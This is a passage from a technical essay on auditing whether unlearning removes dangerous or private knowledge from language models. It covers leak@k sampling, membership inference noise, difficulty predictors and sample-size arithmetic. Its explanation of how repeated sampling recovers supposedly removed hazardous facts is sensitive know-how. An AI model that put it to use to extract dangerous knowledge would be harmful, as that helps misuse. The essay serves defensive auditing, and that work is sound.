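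The models also answered in their own words, with OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge. RMU again leaked more as *k* grew under highly random sampling, and hardly leaked at all when temperature and top-p were both 0.2. In one case, the RMU model chose a wrong option while its explanation named part of the right answer. NPO leaked almost nothing, largely because it wrote gibberish or replaced key words with strings of symbols.

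This contrast probably overstates how much more RMU's model knows. The judge also gave credit for relevant knowledge that didn't directly support the right answer, so a model that still writes fluently about biology has 128 chances to earn credit that a model writing gibberish can't get. Gibberish is acceptable to someone worried only about misuse, but the damage may extend beyond the dangerous questions. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found that methods with similar forgetting scores can differ widely in how far the damage extends. Even RMU, one of the more targeted methods they tested, made Llama-3.1-8B about 10,000 times worse at predicting hazardous text, as measured by perplexity, and about 100 times worse on related text it was supposed to keep. Its predictions of general text were unaffected.

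### Training against the leaks

RULE, short for Robust Unlearning under LEak@k, uses the model's own leaks as training material. On TOFU it works as follows:

1. The developer unlearns the forget set with an existing method such as GradDiff.
2. The developer samples 20 answers to every forget question and 5 to every retain question.
3. The judging model picks out the correct answers. Those to forget questions join the forget set, and those to retain questions join the retain set.
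4. The developer unlearns again with the enlarged sets, then repeats steps 2 to 4 until there have been three rounds.

The whole procedure takes about two hours, compared with ten minutes for the initial unlearning. Generating answers takes more than half of the two hours. That is manageable for a small model and 400 questions, but larger models and more questions take longer.

An average limits the worst case when it is smaller than one item's share of the test. RULE-GradDiff's leak@1 is 0.001, and a question that leaked every time would alone raise the average over 400 questions by 0.0025, so no question did. Allowing for rounding, the most exposed question can have leaked in at most about 60% of its samples. But the leak@128 of 0.041 means that an attacker who made 128 attempts at each question could expect about 16 to leak. Reisizadeh and colleagues call RULE "an initial step" in their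 abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

The test also favours RULE. The same judging model selects the training answers and later scores the result, and on TOFU the training questions also appear to be the test questions. Other wordings of those questions might reveal more. For MUSE, the team wrote separate training questions and checked that none appeared in the test, which is fairer.

RULE's score is also far below the retrained baseline's 0.622. The RULE model avoids the correct answers, whereas a model that had never heard of these authors would often guess them by luck. When a question has few plausible answers, this avoidance can reveal the correct one. If a model that was never trained on an author gives five genres over 128 attempts, and the RULE model gives only four of them, the missing genre is probably the answer.

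## Which items tend to survive removal?

Asking every question 128 times takes a lot of compute, so an auditor would like to know which items are likely to survive removal and test those first. Studies seem to give opposite answers. One finds that rare records are the hardest to unlearn, and another finds that the hardest are the facts that appear most often in a model's training data.

### Rare details leave the clearest traces

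Unlearning tests usually pick the forget set at random, so it is unlikely to include unusual records. *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the Enron collection of 535,703 emails. Among the phone numbers in those emails, the Houston area code 713 occurs 135,307 times and the Allentown code 484 occurs once.

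They compared three forget sets of equal size: random emails with phone numbers, the same emails with every area code changed to 484, and real emails with the rarest codes. In the second set, only the area code differs from the first, so any extra leakage must come from the code. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 10,000 emails and unlearned 1% of them. The score is MUSE's privacy criterion, the relative gap in AUC from the retrained baseline, so zero is ideal. These results are for an attack called Min-K%, which looks at the least probable tokens in a text:

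| Method | Random emails | Same emails with code 484 | Emails with the rarest codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| SCRUB | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
| Retraining the last layers | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |

Wei and colleagues compared leakage of rare and ordinary details across six unlearning methods, three attacks, three datasets and two models. In most combinations, the rare details leaked at least 20% more than the ordinary ones. Most of the exceptions on the Enron phone numbers came from Llama-2 7B. Gradient ascent, for example, pushed that model past the retrained baseline, and further on ordinary emails than on rare ones.

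Before any unlearning (the first row), the emails with code 484 already leaked 49% more than the random ones, and the emails with the rarest codes leaked 75% more. Gradient ascent then removed about half of the leak for random emails, 46% for those with code 484 and 67% for those with the rarest codes. So rare details may not resist unlearning any more than common ones do. They start out more exposed, so a method that removes the same share of the leak from every group leaves them more exposed at the end.

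Wei and colleagues corrected the choice of records but kept a score built on AUC, so their results don't show how exposed the worst single email is. All 100 altered emails also carry the same area code, 484, so that code is no longer rare in the training data, and each altered email may help the model learn the others. The real emails with the rarest codes avoid this problem, but they may differ from the random ones in more than the area code.

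### Frequent facts are hard to erase

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) tested how often a fact must appear in training before it becomes hard to remove. They generated 10,000 fake biographies and made a sixth of them appear ten times as often as the rest, in varied wording. They trained four small GPT-2 models from scratch on the biographies, along with questions and answers about half of the people. Then they unlearned one attribute, such as the employer, using questions about either the people who appeared more often or the people who appeared less often.

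After gradient ascent, the smallest model scored well below 20% on the unlearned questions for both the frequent and the infrequent people. An auditor who only asked questions would have seen no difference between the groups. But the researchers also gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it continue up to the employer. On this test, it scored about 20 points higher for the frequent people.

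The choice of test mattered more in larger models, which got worse at answering the unlearned questions but better at completing the matching biographies. The models tested had at most 210 million parameters, far fewer than most language models that would be audited for dangerous knowledge. The effect of frequency did not appear when the researchers trained the model to answer "I don't know". Biography completion stayed above 98% for both groups, so this method had removed nothing from either.

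The team repeated the experiment with real facts in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occur within 200 tokens of each other. In each of three datasets, the frequent facts were at least 100 times as common as the rare ones. Removal weakened the rare facts more than the frequent ones. In some cases the model also stopped giving the frequent facts in its answers, but it still scored at least 99% when asked whether a given answer was true or false.

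Scientific claims may follow the same pattern. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer science papers, unlearned one set and tested both. With GradDiff, accuracy fell from 94% to 58% on the unlearned set but only from 89% to 88% on the other. Some papers were among the most forgotten with every method tested. Paul and colleagues suspect that fewer other documents in the training data repeat these papers' claims, and they use citation counts as a rough measure of that repetition. The evidence is weak, partly because nine of the ten most forgotten papers also had more questions than 80% of the papers in the benchmark, which gave them more chances to show an error.

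Their results also show how much an item's apparent survival depends on the question asked. The model got 68 of the 101 true-or-false questions in the unlearned set wrong, clearly worse than chance, but it got all 101 in the other set right. It had apparently learned to give the wrong answer to particular questions about claims it still knew.

### Traces of a record and knowledge of a fact

The two studies that seem to conflict count different things. Wei and colleagues look at rare types of detail in the Enron emails, while Krishnan and colleagues vary how often the model is trained on a particular fact. More importantly, Wei and colleagues compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. Krishnan and colleagues test only whether the model still retains the fact.

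The memorisation score, which comes from earlier work on why models memorise, makes the difference precise. For one training example, it is

memorisation = chance of a correct answer if the model trained on the example − chance if it trained on everything else

Two invented cases show how this works:

| Example | Correct if trained on it | Correct if not | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 5,000 documents that name a capital city | 99% | 99% | 0 |
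| The only email with a certain phone number | 60% | 0% | 0.6 |

The privacy standard requires unlearning the phone number but not the document about the capital, because a model that never read that document would behave the same way. Under the safety standard, the capital is harder to remove than the phone number, because deleting any one document leaves the model just as able to answer. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) likewise links difficulty to both the data to be deleted and how strict the comparison with retraining is.

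In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024) found that image classifiers still correctly classified most pictures with low memorisation scores after several methods had been used to unlearn them. The models could infer the labels from similar pictures. But accuracy could fall sharply on highly memorised pictures.

The dangerous facts most likely to survive removal are those that many documents repeat or imply. This is partly reassuring, because such facts are often easy to find elsewhere. The worrying ones are common in the technical literature a model was trained on but hard for a beginner to find or recognise. A detail from a single paper is less likely to survive, if only because the model may never have learned it.

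### Searching for the worst forget set

Instead of guessing which examples are hard, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging Forgets*, had a computer search for them. Their search is a bi-level optimisation, meaning that one optimisation problem contains another. Each training example *i* gets a weight *wᵢ* of 1 if it is in the forget set and 0 if it is not. The inner problem unlearns whatever set the weights select, which gives a model θ(*w*). The outer problem looks for the weights that minimise

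Σ *wᵢ* × loss of θ(*w*) on example *i* + γ × Σ *wᵢ*²

with the size of the forget set fixed. A low loss after unlearning means that the model still predicts the example well, so the search finds the set on which unlearning achieves least. (The second term, with a small constant γ, keeps the search stable.)

Trying every possible set is out of the question, so the procedure improves the weights gradually:

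1. Let each weight take any value between 0 and 1, and start from a random selection.
2. Unlearn with the current weights for ten passes through the data.
3. Raise the weights of examples that the unlearned model still predicts well, and lower the others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 20 times, then put the examples with the highest weights in the forget set.

Step 3 would normally require working out how a small change in each weight alters the whole unlearning run. Fan and colleagues avoid this by using only the sign of each gradient during unlearning. A tiny change in a weight almost never flips a sign, so they can treat the effect as zero.

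The search selected 10% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures. The "unseen" columns give the share of forgotten pictures that a membership attack classifies as never used in training. SalUn gives the forgotten pictures wrong labels and updates only the parameters that matter most for them.

| Method | Error, random set | Error, worst-case set | "Unseen", random set | "Unseen", worst-case set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
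| Retraining from scratch | 5.3% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 0.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 5.1% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| SCRUB | 12.4% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.0% |
| SalUn | 1.5% | 1.0% | 16.2% | 96.4% |

A model that never trained on the worst-case pictures still classifies all of them correctly (top row), so these pictures are the most redundant in the dataset. When they were left out of training, accuracy on new pictures rose slightly, from 94.4% to 94.7%. In a dataset of celebrity faces where most blond people are women, a large part of the worst-case set was blond women. *MUBox* (2025) also reports that retraining leaves accuracy three points higher on a worst-case forget set, and concludes that every method it tested fails there.

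Whether this counts as failure again depends on the standard. For privacy, the worst-case set is easy for SCRUB and fine-tuning, which match retraining almost perfectly on it. SalUn, however, departs from retraining. Its wrong labels cause the attack to identify 96% of the pictures as unseen, yet the model still classifies 99% of them correctly. An auditor who relied on the attack would call this a success, a conclusion Fan and colleagues warn against. If the goal is to make the model unable to recognise the pictures, all four methods failed, including retraining.

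The search looks for the items that matter to a safety auditor, those a model can still answer after removal. But it needs a list of candidate items to start from, and it evaluates sets rather than individual items, so an item in the worst set might be easy to remove on its own.

### Predicting difficulty before removal

The memorisation score can predict which items are difficult for a given type of method to remove. Zhao and colleagues unlearned three sets of 3,000 pictures, those with the lowest scores, the highest scores and the scores closest to 0.5. For each of the forget, retain and test sets, they subtracted the accuracy gap between the unlearned and retrained models from 1, then multiplied the three results to measure success. Most methods did worse as memorisation rose. SalUn and another method that uses wrong labels did better as it rose, because they sharply lower accuracy on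 the forget set, as retraining does for memorised pictures but not for ordinary ones.

They also found that unlearning is harder when the forget and retain sets are more entangled, meaning the model represents their pictures in similar ways. Every method they tried did worse on highly entangled sets.

These predictions were good enough to improve unlearning. When the researchers split a mixed forget set into three parts by memorisation and unlearned them in turn, SalUn's score on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.73 to 0.89. Splitting the set into three at random gave no improvement. The best result, 0.965, came from leaving the least memorised pictures alone, fine-tuning for the middle group and using SalUn on the most memorised. But this score is built from averages, and the method, which appears as RUM in the earlier comparison of per-example attacks, did poorly against RULI.

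Computing memorisation exactly takes many training runs, with and without each example. Zhao and colleagues found that a score based on the model's confidence needs less compute and gives similar results for images. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, also use memorisation to rank forget sets by difficulty.

For language models, Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, propose a predictor that needs no extra training. Their Memory Removal Difficulty (MRD) measures how much a text's probability changes when someone adds small random noise δ to the model's weights θ. If *Pₜ* is the logarithm of the probability the model gives to token *t*, then

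MRD = | average over δ of Σₜ (*Pₜ*(θ) − *Pₜ*(θ + δ)) ÷ *Pₜ*(θ) |

Despite the name, a *low* MRD means that a text is hard to remove. The idea comes from the observation that people's long-established memories tend to survive minor brain injuries. Texts that appeared often in the model's training data, or that the model already assigned a high probability, had lower MRDs, which agrees with the results on frequent facts.

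To check the prediction, Feng and colleagues took ten random samples from TOFU and ten from WMDP and counted the updates that several methods needed to unlearn each one. The counts followed the MRD closely, and different methods ranked the samples in broadly the same order. But ten samples per benchmark are very few, and needing more updates doesn't mean an item will survive, because the developer can keep going until it is gone. The printed MRD formula also adds up the changes over all tokens without dividing by their number, so a text could get a high MRD just for being long. It lets increases and decreases cancel before taking the absolute value, whereas the published algorithm averages the absolute size of each change.

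The newest predictor looks inside the model. A circuit is the set of connections between a model's components that matter most for a particular answer. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, first use a search like Fan and colleagues' to find some easy and some hard examples, and extract a typical circuit for each group. They then compare any other item's circuit with these two. If *s*ₑ is its similarity to the easy circuit and *s*ₕ its similarity to the hard one,

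difficulty = (1 − *s*ₑ) ÷ ((1 − *s*ₑ) + (1 − *s*ₕ))

An item with a similarity of 0.8 to the easy circuit and 0.6 to the hard one would score about 0.33 (0.2 ÷ 0.6) on a scale from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard). Easy circuits mostly use connections in the early and middle layers, while hard ones rely more on late layers.

The difficulty score did separate sets of TOFU questions. Averaged over four methods, unlearning efficacy (100 minus the model's score on the forgotten questions) was 57.8 on the standard forget set, 43.7 on a set with high difficulty scores and 61.1 on a set with low ones. These are set averages, so they don't show how often an individual question with a high difficulty score survives. Some of the difficulty may also come from questions being easy to guess. TOFU's genre questions are easy to guess, and the word "genre" occurs 45 times in the questions behind the hard circuit and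 28 times in those behind the easy one.

Cheng and colleagues also compared their score with MRD, converted so that high values mean hard. The correlation was −0.27, so questions that are hard by one score tend to be slightly easier by the other. If both scores measured the same difficulty, the correlation should be strongly positive. Extracting circuits takes a lot of computation, and finding easy and hard examples requires several unlearning runs before any item can be scored.

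### Choosing test items when the hardest are unknown

None of these predictors is reliable enough to decide alone which items an auditor can skip. Apart from the ten WMDP samples, the evidence comes from pictures, emails, invented people and general knowledge. A predictor can still improve the odds, as an invented case shows. Suppose ten of 1,000 dangerous items survive a removal, and the auditor has time to test 100 of them thoroughly. A predictor marks 200 items as likely to survive. The table gives the chance that the auditor's sample contains none of the ten:

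| Where the ten survivors are | 100 random items | 100 marked items | 50 marked and 50 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six marked, four not | 35% | 1.4% | 13% |
| None marked | 35% | 100% | 52% |

Testing only the marked items works very well if the predictor is good, but fails completely if it has a blind spot. Splitting the sample gives up some of the gain to protect against blind spots, which are a realistic concern because MRD and the circuit score disagree so much.

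A developer can start by counting how often each dangerous fact occurs in the training data, as Krishnan and colleagues did for capitals. The marked group should include facts that many retained documents repeat or imply. It should also include details that the original model gave with confidence although few documents contain them, because the developer may have overlooked them when assembling the forget set. An outside auditor usually can't count occurrences, but can test the original model on the same items if the developer provides access. Items that model can't answer correctly need no removal test.

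An audit should report each group's results separately, because averaging them would hide the effect of which items were chosen. Wei and colleagues propose reporting the largest leak among their three forget sets. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) similarly tests each item with several paraphrases of the question and counts the worst result. This would have caught the cases where one answer from Paul and colleagues' model denied a claim and the next confirmed it.

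Auditors should test items that are hard to remove, but they should also test any item that would be enough for someone to cause serious harm, even when every predictor indicates that it is easy to remove.

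## How can an auditor test single items without being misled by noise?

Even with the right items, each result depends partly on chance. Chance mostly cancels out in an average, but it has a larger effect on a list of worst cases, because an item can top the list either because it is exposed or because of noise. Anyone who replaces the average with such a list needs to know how much of the list would change if they ran the test again.

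### The same attack, twelve times

In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues measured this for LiRA, the attack based on shadow models. They ran it twelve times on CIFAR-10 with the same pictures and settings, changing only the random seed. Each run used 256 models, and each picture was in the training data of half of them. A picture counted as vulnerable if LiRA correctly identified it as training data for at least one of those 128 models, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.001%.

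Any two runs agreed on about half of the pictures that either flagged. Across all twelve runs, LiRA flagged 4,833 pictures at least once but only 367 every time, an overlap of 7.6%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the overlap was 15.2%.

Part of this instability comes from the counting rule. Suppose a picture has a fixed risk of being identified by LiRA in one out of every 128 models that trained on it. The picture then has a 63% chance of making the list in any one run, but only a 0.4% chance of making it twelve times in a row. If the risk is 3%, the chance of making all twelve lists is 78%.

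The rule doesn't explain everything. A stricter count included a picture only if LiRA identified it in at least 64 of the 128 models, with no false alarm in the other 128. Across twelve runs, 401 pictures qualified at least once, but none qualified in every run. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues conclude that a picture's vulnerability depends partly on chance during training.

The rankings were more stable than the lists. When the researchers ranked all 50,000 pictures by how far apart their "in" and "out" scores were, the average correlation between two runs was 0.835, where 1 means the same order. Agreement was weakest at the very top:

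| Part of the ranking | Pictures in it | Shared by two runs, on average | Shared by all twelve runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1% | 50 | 26 | 6 |
| Top 1% | 500 | 330 | 134 |
| Top 10% | 5,000 | 4,157 | 2,633 |

About 90% of the pictures that made the top 1% in one run but missed it in another were still in the top 6%. An auditor looking for the 500 most exposed pictures would therefore be safer retesting the top 3,000 from one run than trusting the top 500.

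However, a developer releases one particular model, and an attacker queries that model. If it outputs a dangerous fact, it doesn't matter that a retrained copy might not. The instability matters when someone uses one model to judge a removal method, or assumes that one version's result will hold for the next.

### One threshold, many false positive rates

Testers seldom have enough models to measure a very low false positive rate (FPR) for each example, so they pool the scores of all examples and set one threshold. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the pooled FPR is the average of the examples' own FPRs, which can differ widely. A pooled FPR of 1% over 100 examples could mean 1% for each of them, or 10% for ten of them and zero for the rest. A flag on one of those ten is much weaker evidence than the pooled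 rate suggests.

The remedy from Jälkö and colleagues needs no extra models. For each example, the tester finds the mean and standard deviation of the non-member scores, which come from models that did not train on that example. The tester then subtracts this mean from all the example's scores and divides by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rescaled non-member scores have the same distribution for every example, so a single threshold gives every example the same false positive rate (FPR). In tests on census records and images at an FPR of 1%, ordinary pooling overstated the average true positive rate. Rescaling came close to a reference that used 4,096 models, even when it used only 64. The result is still an average, and Jälkö and colleagues warn against using it to judge the worst case.

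They also show that drawing all the training sets from one fixed pool inflates the results. LiRA's shadow models usually train on random halves of one collection. Because their training sets overlap, their scores vary less than they would if each model had trained on fresh data. If *N* is the size of each training set and *N*₊ the size of the pool, the variance shrinks by a factor of about

1 − *N* ÷ *N*₊

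which is one half when each model trains on half the pool. With less variance, the "in" and "out" scores look further apart than they are. Suppose the two bell curves are really one standard deviation apart:

| | Fresh data for each model | Random halves of one pool |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the curves, in standard deviations | 1 | 1.41 |
| AUC | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 1.8% | 4.7% |

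This error raises the AUC by a tenth but more than doubles the TPR at a low FPR, the measure that privacy researchers adopted to examine the tail.

Dividing the measured variances by the same factor corrects the bias, but it overcorrects when some of the variation comes from the random seed instead of the data, as apparently happened with the census records. Jälkö and colleagues therefore suggest repeating the experiment with a different ratio of *N* to *N*₊ to separate the two sources of variation.

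Many published figures for single images, including the 99.9% TPR for the most exposed CIFAR-10 image, come from random halves of one collection. If that image's scores follow equally wide bell curves, the simple correction would lower its figure to about 90%. The image is still highly exposed, but the extra decimal place is unreliable.

### Attacks that disagree with each other

Noise also comes from the attacker's side. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, kept the target model fixed and rebuilt seven attacks six times each with different seeds. For every attack that involves randomness, two copies shared on average less than 40% of the members that either of them detected. This was at a lenient FPR of 10%. (Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues cite the result as if it were for 0.1%.)

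A reproducible test can still find nothing. The only perfectly consistent attack was the simple loss threshold, which involves no randomness, but it could not confidently identify anyone in the original LiRA experiments.

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, for most attacks, every copy of the attack detected fewer than ten of the same members out of about 15,000. For most pairs of attacks, the sets of members that each attack consistently detected overlapped by less than 10%, even at a false positive rate of 10%. An unlearning test that uses one copy of one attack can therefore pass examples that another copy or another attack would identify.

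Wang and colleagues combined four attacks. They ran six copies of each, took a majority vote among each attack's copies, and counted every member that at least one attack detected. On CIFAR-10, this raised the TPR at 0.1% FPR from 1.0% for the best single attack to 5.6%. Their version of LiRA used only 20 shadow models. Using more would probably make the test more consistent, although adding shadow models helped only a little in their experiments.

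How to combine results from the copies depends on what the auditor wants to show. Evidence that a record leaked is strongest when all copies agree, because agreement removes most false alarms. To show that nothing leaked, the auditor should retest every record that any copy flagged.

### Strong attacks on language models

These results come from classifiers of images and tables. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested membership inference on language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* and found that attacks barely beat guessing in most settings. They attributed this to training on very large datasets for only a few passes, and to the blurred line between members and non-members. Small edits to a training text could also make an attack classify it as a non-member, even when its meaning barely changed.

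Earlier research on large language models mostly used weak attacks that don't require training shadow models. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models with up to a billion parameters to test whether a strong attack, LiRA, would do better. When each model made one pass through a typical amount of text for its size, LiRA's AUC was between 0.547 and 0.699. It passed 0.7 only in less typical conditions, such as ten passes through the data, which raised the AUC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 to 0.797.

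They then checked how stable the decisions about single texts were. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same texts (about 500,000), changing only the order of the texts. The AUC barely changed from copy to copy, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. But at an FPR of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct identifications were of texts that LiRA flagged in 52 to 75 of the 127 copies, which is statistically indistinguishable from a coin toss. Under a looser definition of instability, the share was 42%.

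An average score can therefore stay nearly the same across training runs while the decisions on single items change. Published error bars may not show this. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark of membership attacks on language models, uses the same seed for all its experiments and computes its uncertainty by resampling the test examples. Its error bars show how much a score might change with different test examples, but not with another training run.

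Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a text as training data and how easily they could extract it from the model. Extraction is closer to what an audit for dangerous knowledge needs to measure. An auditor should therefore ask the model for the knowledge directly and use membership attacks more for their statistical lessons than as a tool.

### How many clean answers clear an item?

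When an auditor questions a finished model, there is no noise from retraining, only the randomness in the model's answers. None of the papers above calculates how many answers an audit of dangerous knowledge would need, but doing so takes only standard binomial arithmetic.

If an item leaks with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* clean answers in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, that chance falls below 5% at *n* = 299, so 299 clean answers give 95% confidence that the leak rate is below 1%. *Pocket Stats, part 3*, a quality control guide from Process Excellence Network, applies the same rule to product tests, where 299 units without a failure give 95% confidence that 99% of units work.

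Clearing a whole list takes more answers per item than clearing a single item. To clear each of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions and be 95% sure that none of these clearances is wrong, an auditor using a Bonferroni correction needs about 1,010 clean answers per item, or almost 1.3 million in total. With only 299 answers per item, if 1,000 of the items leaked 1% of the time, about 50 of them would still look clean.

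The auditor doesn't need the correction if they want only one verdict on the whole model and fail it as soon as any item leaks. With 299 answers per item, an item that leaks 1% of the time has a 95% chance of leaking at least once and so failing the model, no matter how many other items are on the list.

A leak rate of 1% may also be too high, because someone who asks 128 times would have a 72% chance of getting the answer at least once. To be 95% confident that 128 attempts have less than a 5% chance of success, the auditor needs about 7,500 answers for that item without a leak.

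A rule that allows no leaks fails models that should pass, because even a model that never learned an item sometimes guesses it. For example, a model might guess each of 20 critical items 0.1% of the time. If the auditor samples 299 answers per item and allows no leaks, this model passes about once in 400 audits. If the auditor samples 1,000 answers per item and allows up to four leaks for each item, the same model passes 93% of the time, while a model with one item that leaks 1% of the time passes only 3% of the time.

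### False flags on a long list

Multiple-choice questions create the opposite problem, because a model can guess the right answer without knowing it. Suppose a model knows nothing, and the auditor asks each of the 1,273 questions in five different wordings. If its guesses are independent, the model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of answering all five wordings of a given question correctly. The auditor would falsely flag 1.2 questions on average, and would have a 71% chance of falsely flagging at least one.

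Asking for a longer unbroken run of correct answers reduces false flags but misses more real knowledge:

| Correct answers needed for a flag | False flags expected among 1,273 items | Chance of flagging an item the model gets right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 out of 1 | 318 | 90% |
| 3 out of 3 | 20 | 73% |
| 5 out of 5 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 8 out of 8 | 0.02 | 43% |
| 14 out of 20 | 0.04 | 99.8% |

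The last rule does well on both counts because it allows a few mistakes, but it needs 20 wordings per item.

All these figures hold only if the answers are independent, and rewording the question alone does not make them independent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of these questions right. A model that did this would answer about 586 questions correctly in every wording if the options stayed the same. To prevent this, the auditor has to write new false options, vary their length and shuffle them.

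The number of wordings matters for free-form answers too. If an item leaks every time under one wording in 20 and never under the others, an auditor who collects 299 answers to a single randomly chosen wording has a 95% chance of missing the leak. Collecting one answer to each of 59 wordings instead reduces that chance to just under 5%.

### The worst item is partly the unluckiest

Suppose that all 1,273 items leak exactly 1% of the time and the auditor collects 100 answers to each. Items will leak once on average, but in about nine out of ten such audits, the item with the most leaks will have five or six. Reporting 5% or 6% as the worst leak rate would overstate the true rate five or six times over, even if every answer was graded correctly. This is selection bias, because the auditor chose the item for its high result, and that result was high only by luck.

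The auditor can remove the bias by asking again about the items that looked worst and reporting only the new results. An item that looked bad by chance then falls back towards 1%, while a truly exposed one stays high. For example, the auditor might collect 100 answers to every item, then 1,000 new answers to each of the 50 that looked worst. That takes about 177,000 answers, roughly a seventh of the number needed to clear every item separately.

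The procedure that uses fewer samples finds items that leak often, but it doesn't show that the others are safe. An item with a 1% leak rate has a 37% chance of showing no leak in the first round of 100 answers. After correcting for the number of items on the list, an auditor can conclude from 100 clean answers only that an item leaks less than about 10% of the time.

Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) give an example of reporting a maximum in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*. For each of seven medical datasets, they trained 200 models on random groups of patients. They calculated an AUC for every record and gave each patient the highest AUC among their records, since identifying one record is enough to reveal that the patient was in the data. Some patients had nearly perfect scores even though the attack as a whole did little better than guessing.

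The highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high, especially for patients with many records. But the noise here is small. With 100 models trained on a record and 100 not trained on it, the AUC of a record with no real exposure has a standard error of about 0.04. Even among 50,000 such records, the highest AUC would be only about 0.67, so noise can't explain scores above 0.95. Any auditor can run a similar check by calculating how bad the worst item would look if all items were equally safe.

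### A report that shows the tail

Knolle and colleagues report their results as survival curves, which show the share of patients at or above each AUC. On a set of skin photographs, the share with an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from zero for a small network to one in ten for a much larger one. In emergency department data, records of patients on Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, were more than twice as common among the 1% with the highest AUCs as in the whole dataset.

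An auditor of dangerous knowledge could present leak rates in the same way. A complete procedure might look like this:

1. Experts list the items and grade their severity before anyone tests the model. The grade depends on whether the item alone is enough for serious harm and whether people can easily find it elsewhere.
2. The auditor decides how many answers to collect, how to grade them and what counts as a pass, and deposits these rules with an outside party.
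3. The auditor puts each question to the model in many wordings, several times each, with the sampling settings an attacker would choose.
4. A model that never trained on the material answers the same questions, to show how often guesses and grading errors look like leaks.
5. The auditor calculates a leak rate and a confidence interval for every item and both models, corrected for the number of items wherever the report clears items one by one.
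6. The auditor retests the worst items with new wordings and reports the new results.
7. The report gives the mean, the main percentiles, the survival curve and the worst items separately for each grade of severity.

The results for 500 items might look like this (all figures are invented):

| Severity | Items | Mean leak rate | Median | 95th percentile | Worst item, retested | Same item, never-trained model |
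|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 20 | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Serious | 180 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 35% | 34% |
| Minor | 300 | 3.0% | 1.0% | 12% | 88% | 20% |

The average over all 500 items is only 2.0%, which hides how much single items differ. The item that leaks 88% of the time has clearly survived removal, but experts graded it minor. The serious item, at 35%, is easy to guess, since a model that never learned it does about as well. It may still be dangerous, but removal can't fix that. The critical item is the most worrying, although it has the lowest rate of the three. The never-trained model did not produce it once, while someone who asked this model 128 times would have a 91% chance of getting it.

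If the rule allows at most four leaks in 1,000 answers for any critical item, the model fails, because its 1.9% leak rate means 19 leaks. The rule has to exist before the test. Otherwise the developer could decide afterwards that 2% was acceptable, or reclassify the item from "critical" to "serious".

Percentiles can't replace the list of worst items, because they can miss a few leaking items. Model B from the earlier example leaks only two items out of 100, so its 95th percentile is zero. On a list of 1,273 items, even the 99th percentile leaves 12 items above it. Noise also spreads out the survival curve. If every item leaked 1% of the time, a curve drawn from 100 answers per item would run from 0% to about 5%. An auditor can plot the curve that noise alone would produce next to the measured one, so that readers can see the difference.

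### What it costs

A large developer can afford to generate the answers. If 1.3 million answers average 200 tokens each and a million tokens cost $5, the bill is about $1,300. Grading them is harder. If the grading model wrongly accepts 0.5% of answers, it reports about 6,400 false leaks, and a person who spends one minute on each needs more than 100 hours to check them. Comparing the results with the never-trained model's results from the same grader helps, but only if the grader makes the same mistakes on both.

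That comparison model is probably the most expensive part, because someone has to train it on filtered text. A smaller one would cost less, but it might guess less well than a full-size one and so make the removal look worse than it is. If no such model exists, the auditor can pick a false answer that seems as plausible as the true one and count how often the tested model gives it. This only roughly estimates how often the model would give the true answer by luck, because two answers are rarely equally plausible.

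Screening that takes little compute can help an auditor decide which items to test more thoroughly. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) proposes a privacy score that needs no shadow models and recommends it as a first filter for high-risk records. A capability audit could similarly use predictors of which items survive removal. These predictors can justify collecting extra answers for some items, but they don't justify skipping a critical item because its predicted risk is low.

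### What the public can see

A full report would help attackers, because a list of dangerous items with their leak rates shows them which questions to ask and how often to repeat them. The developer of an open-weight model can't withdraw the copies once the list is out, so the audit has to come before the release.

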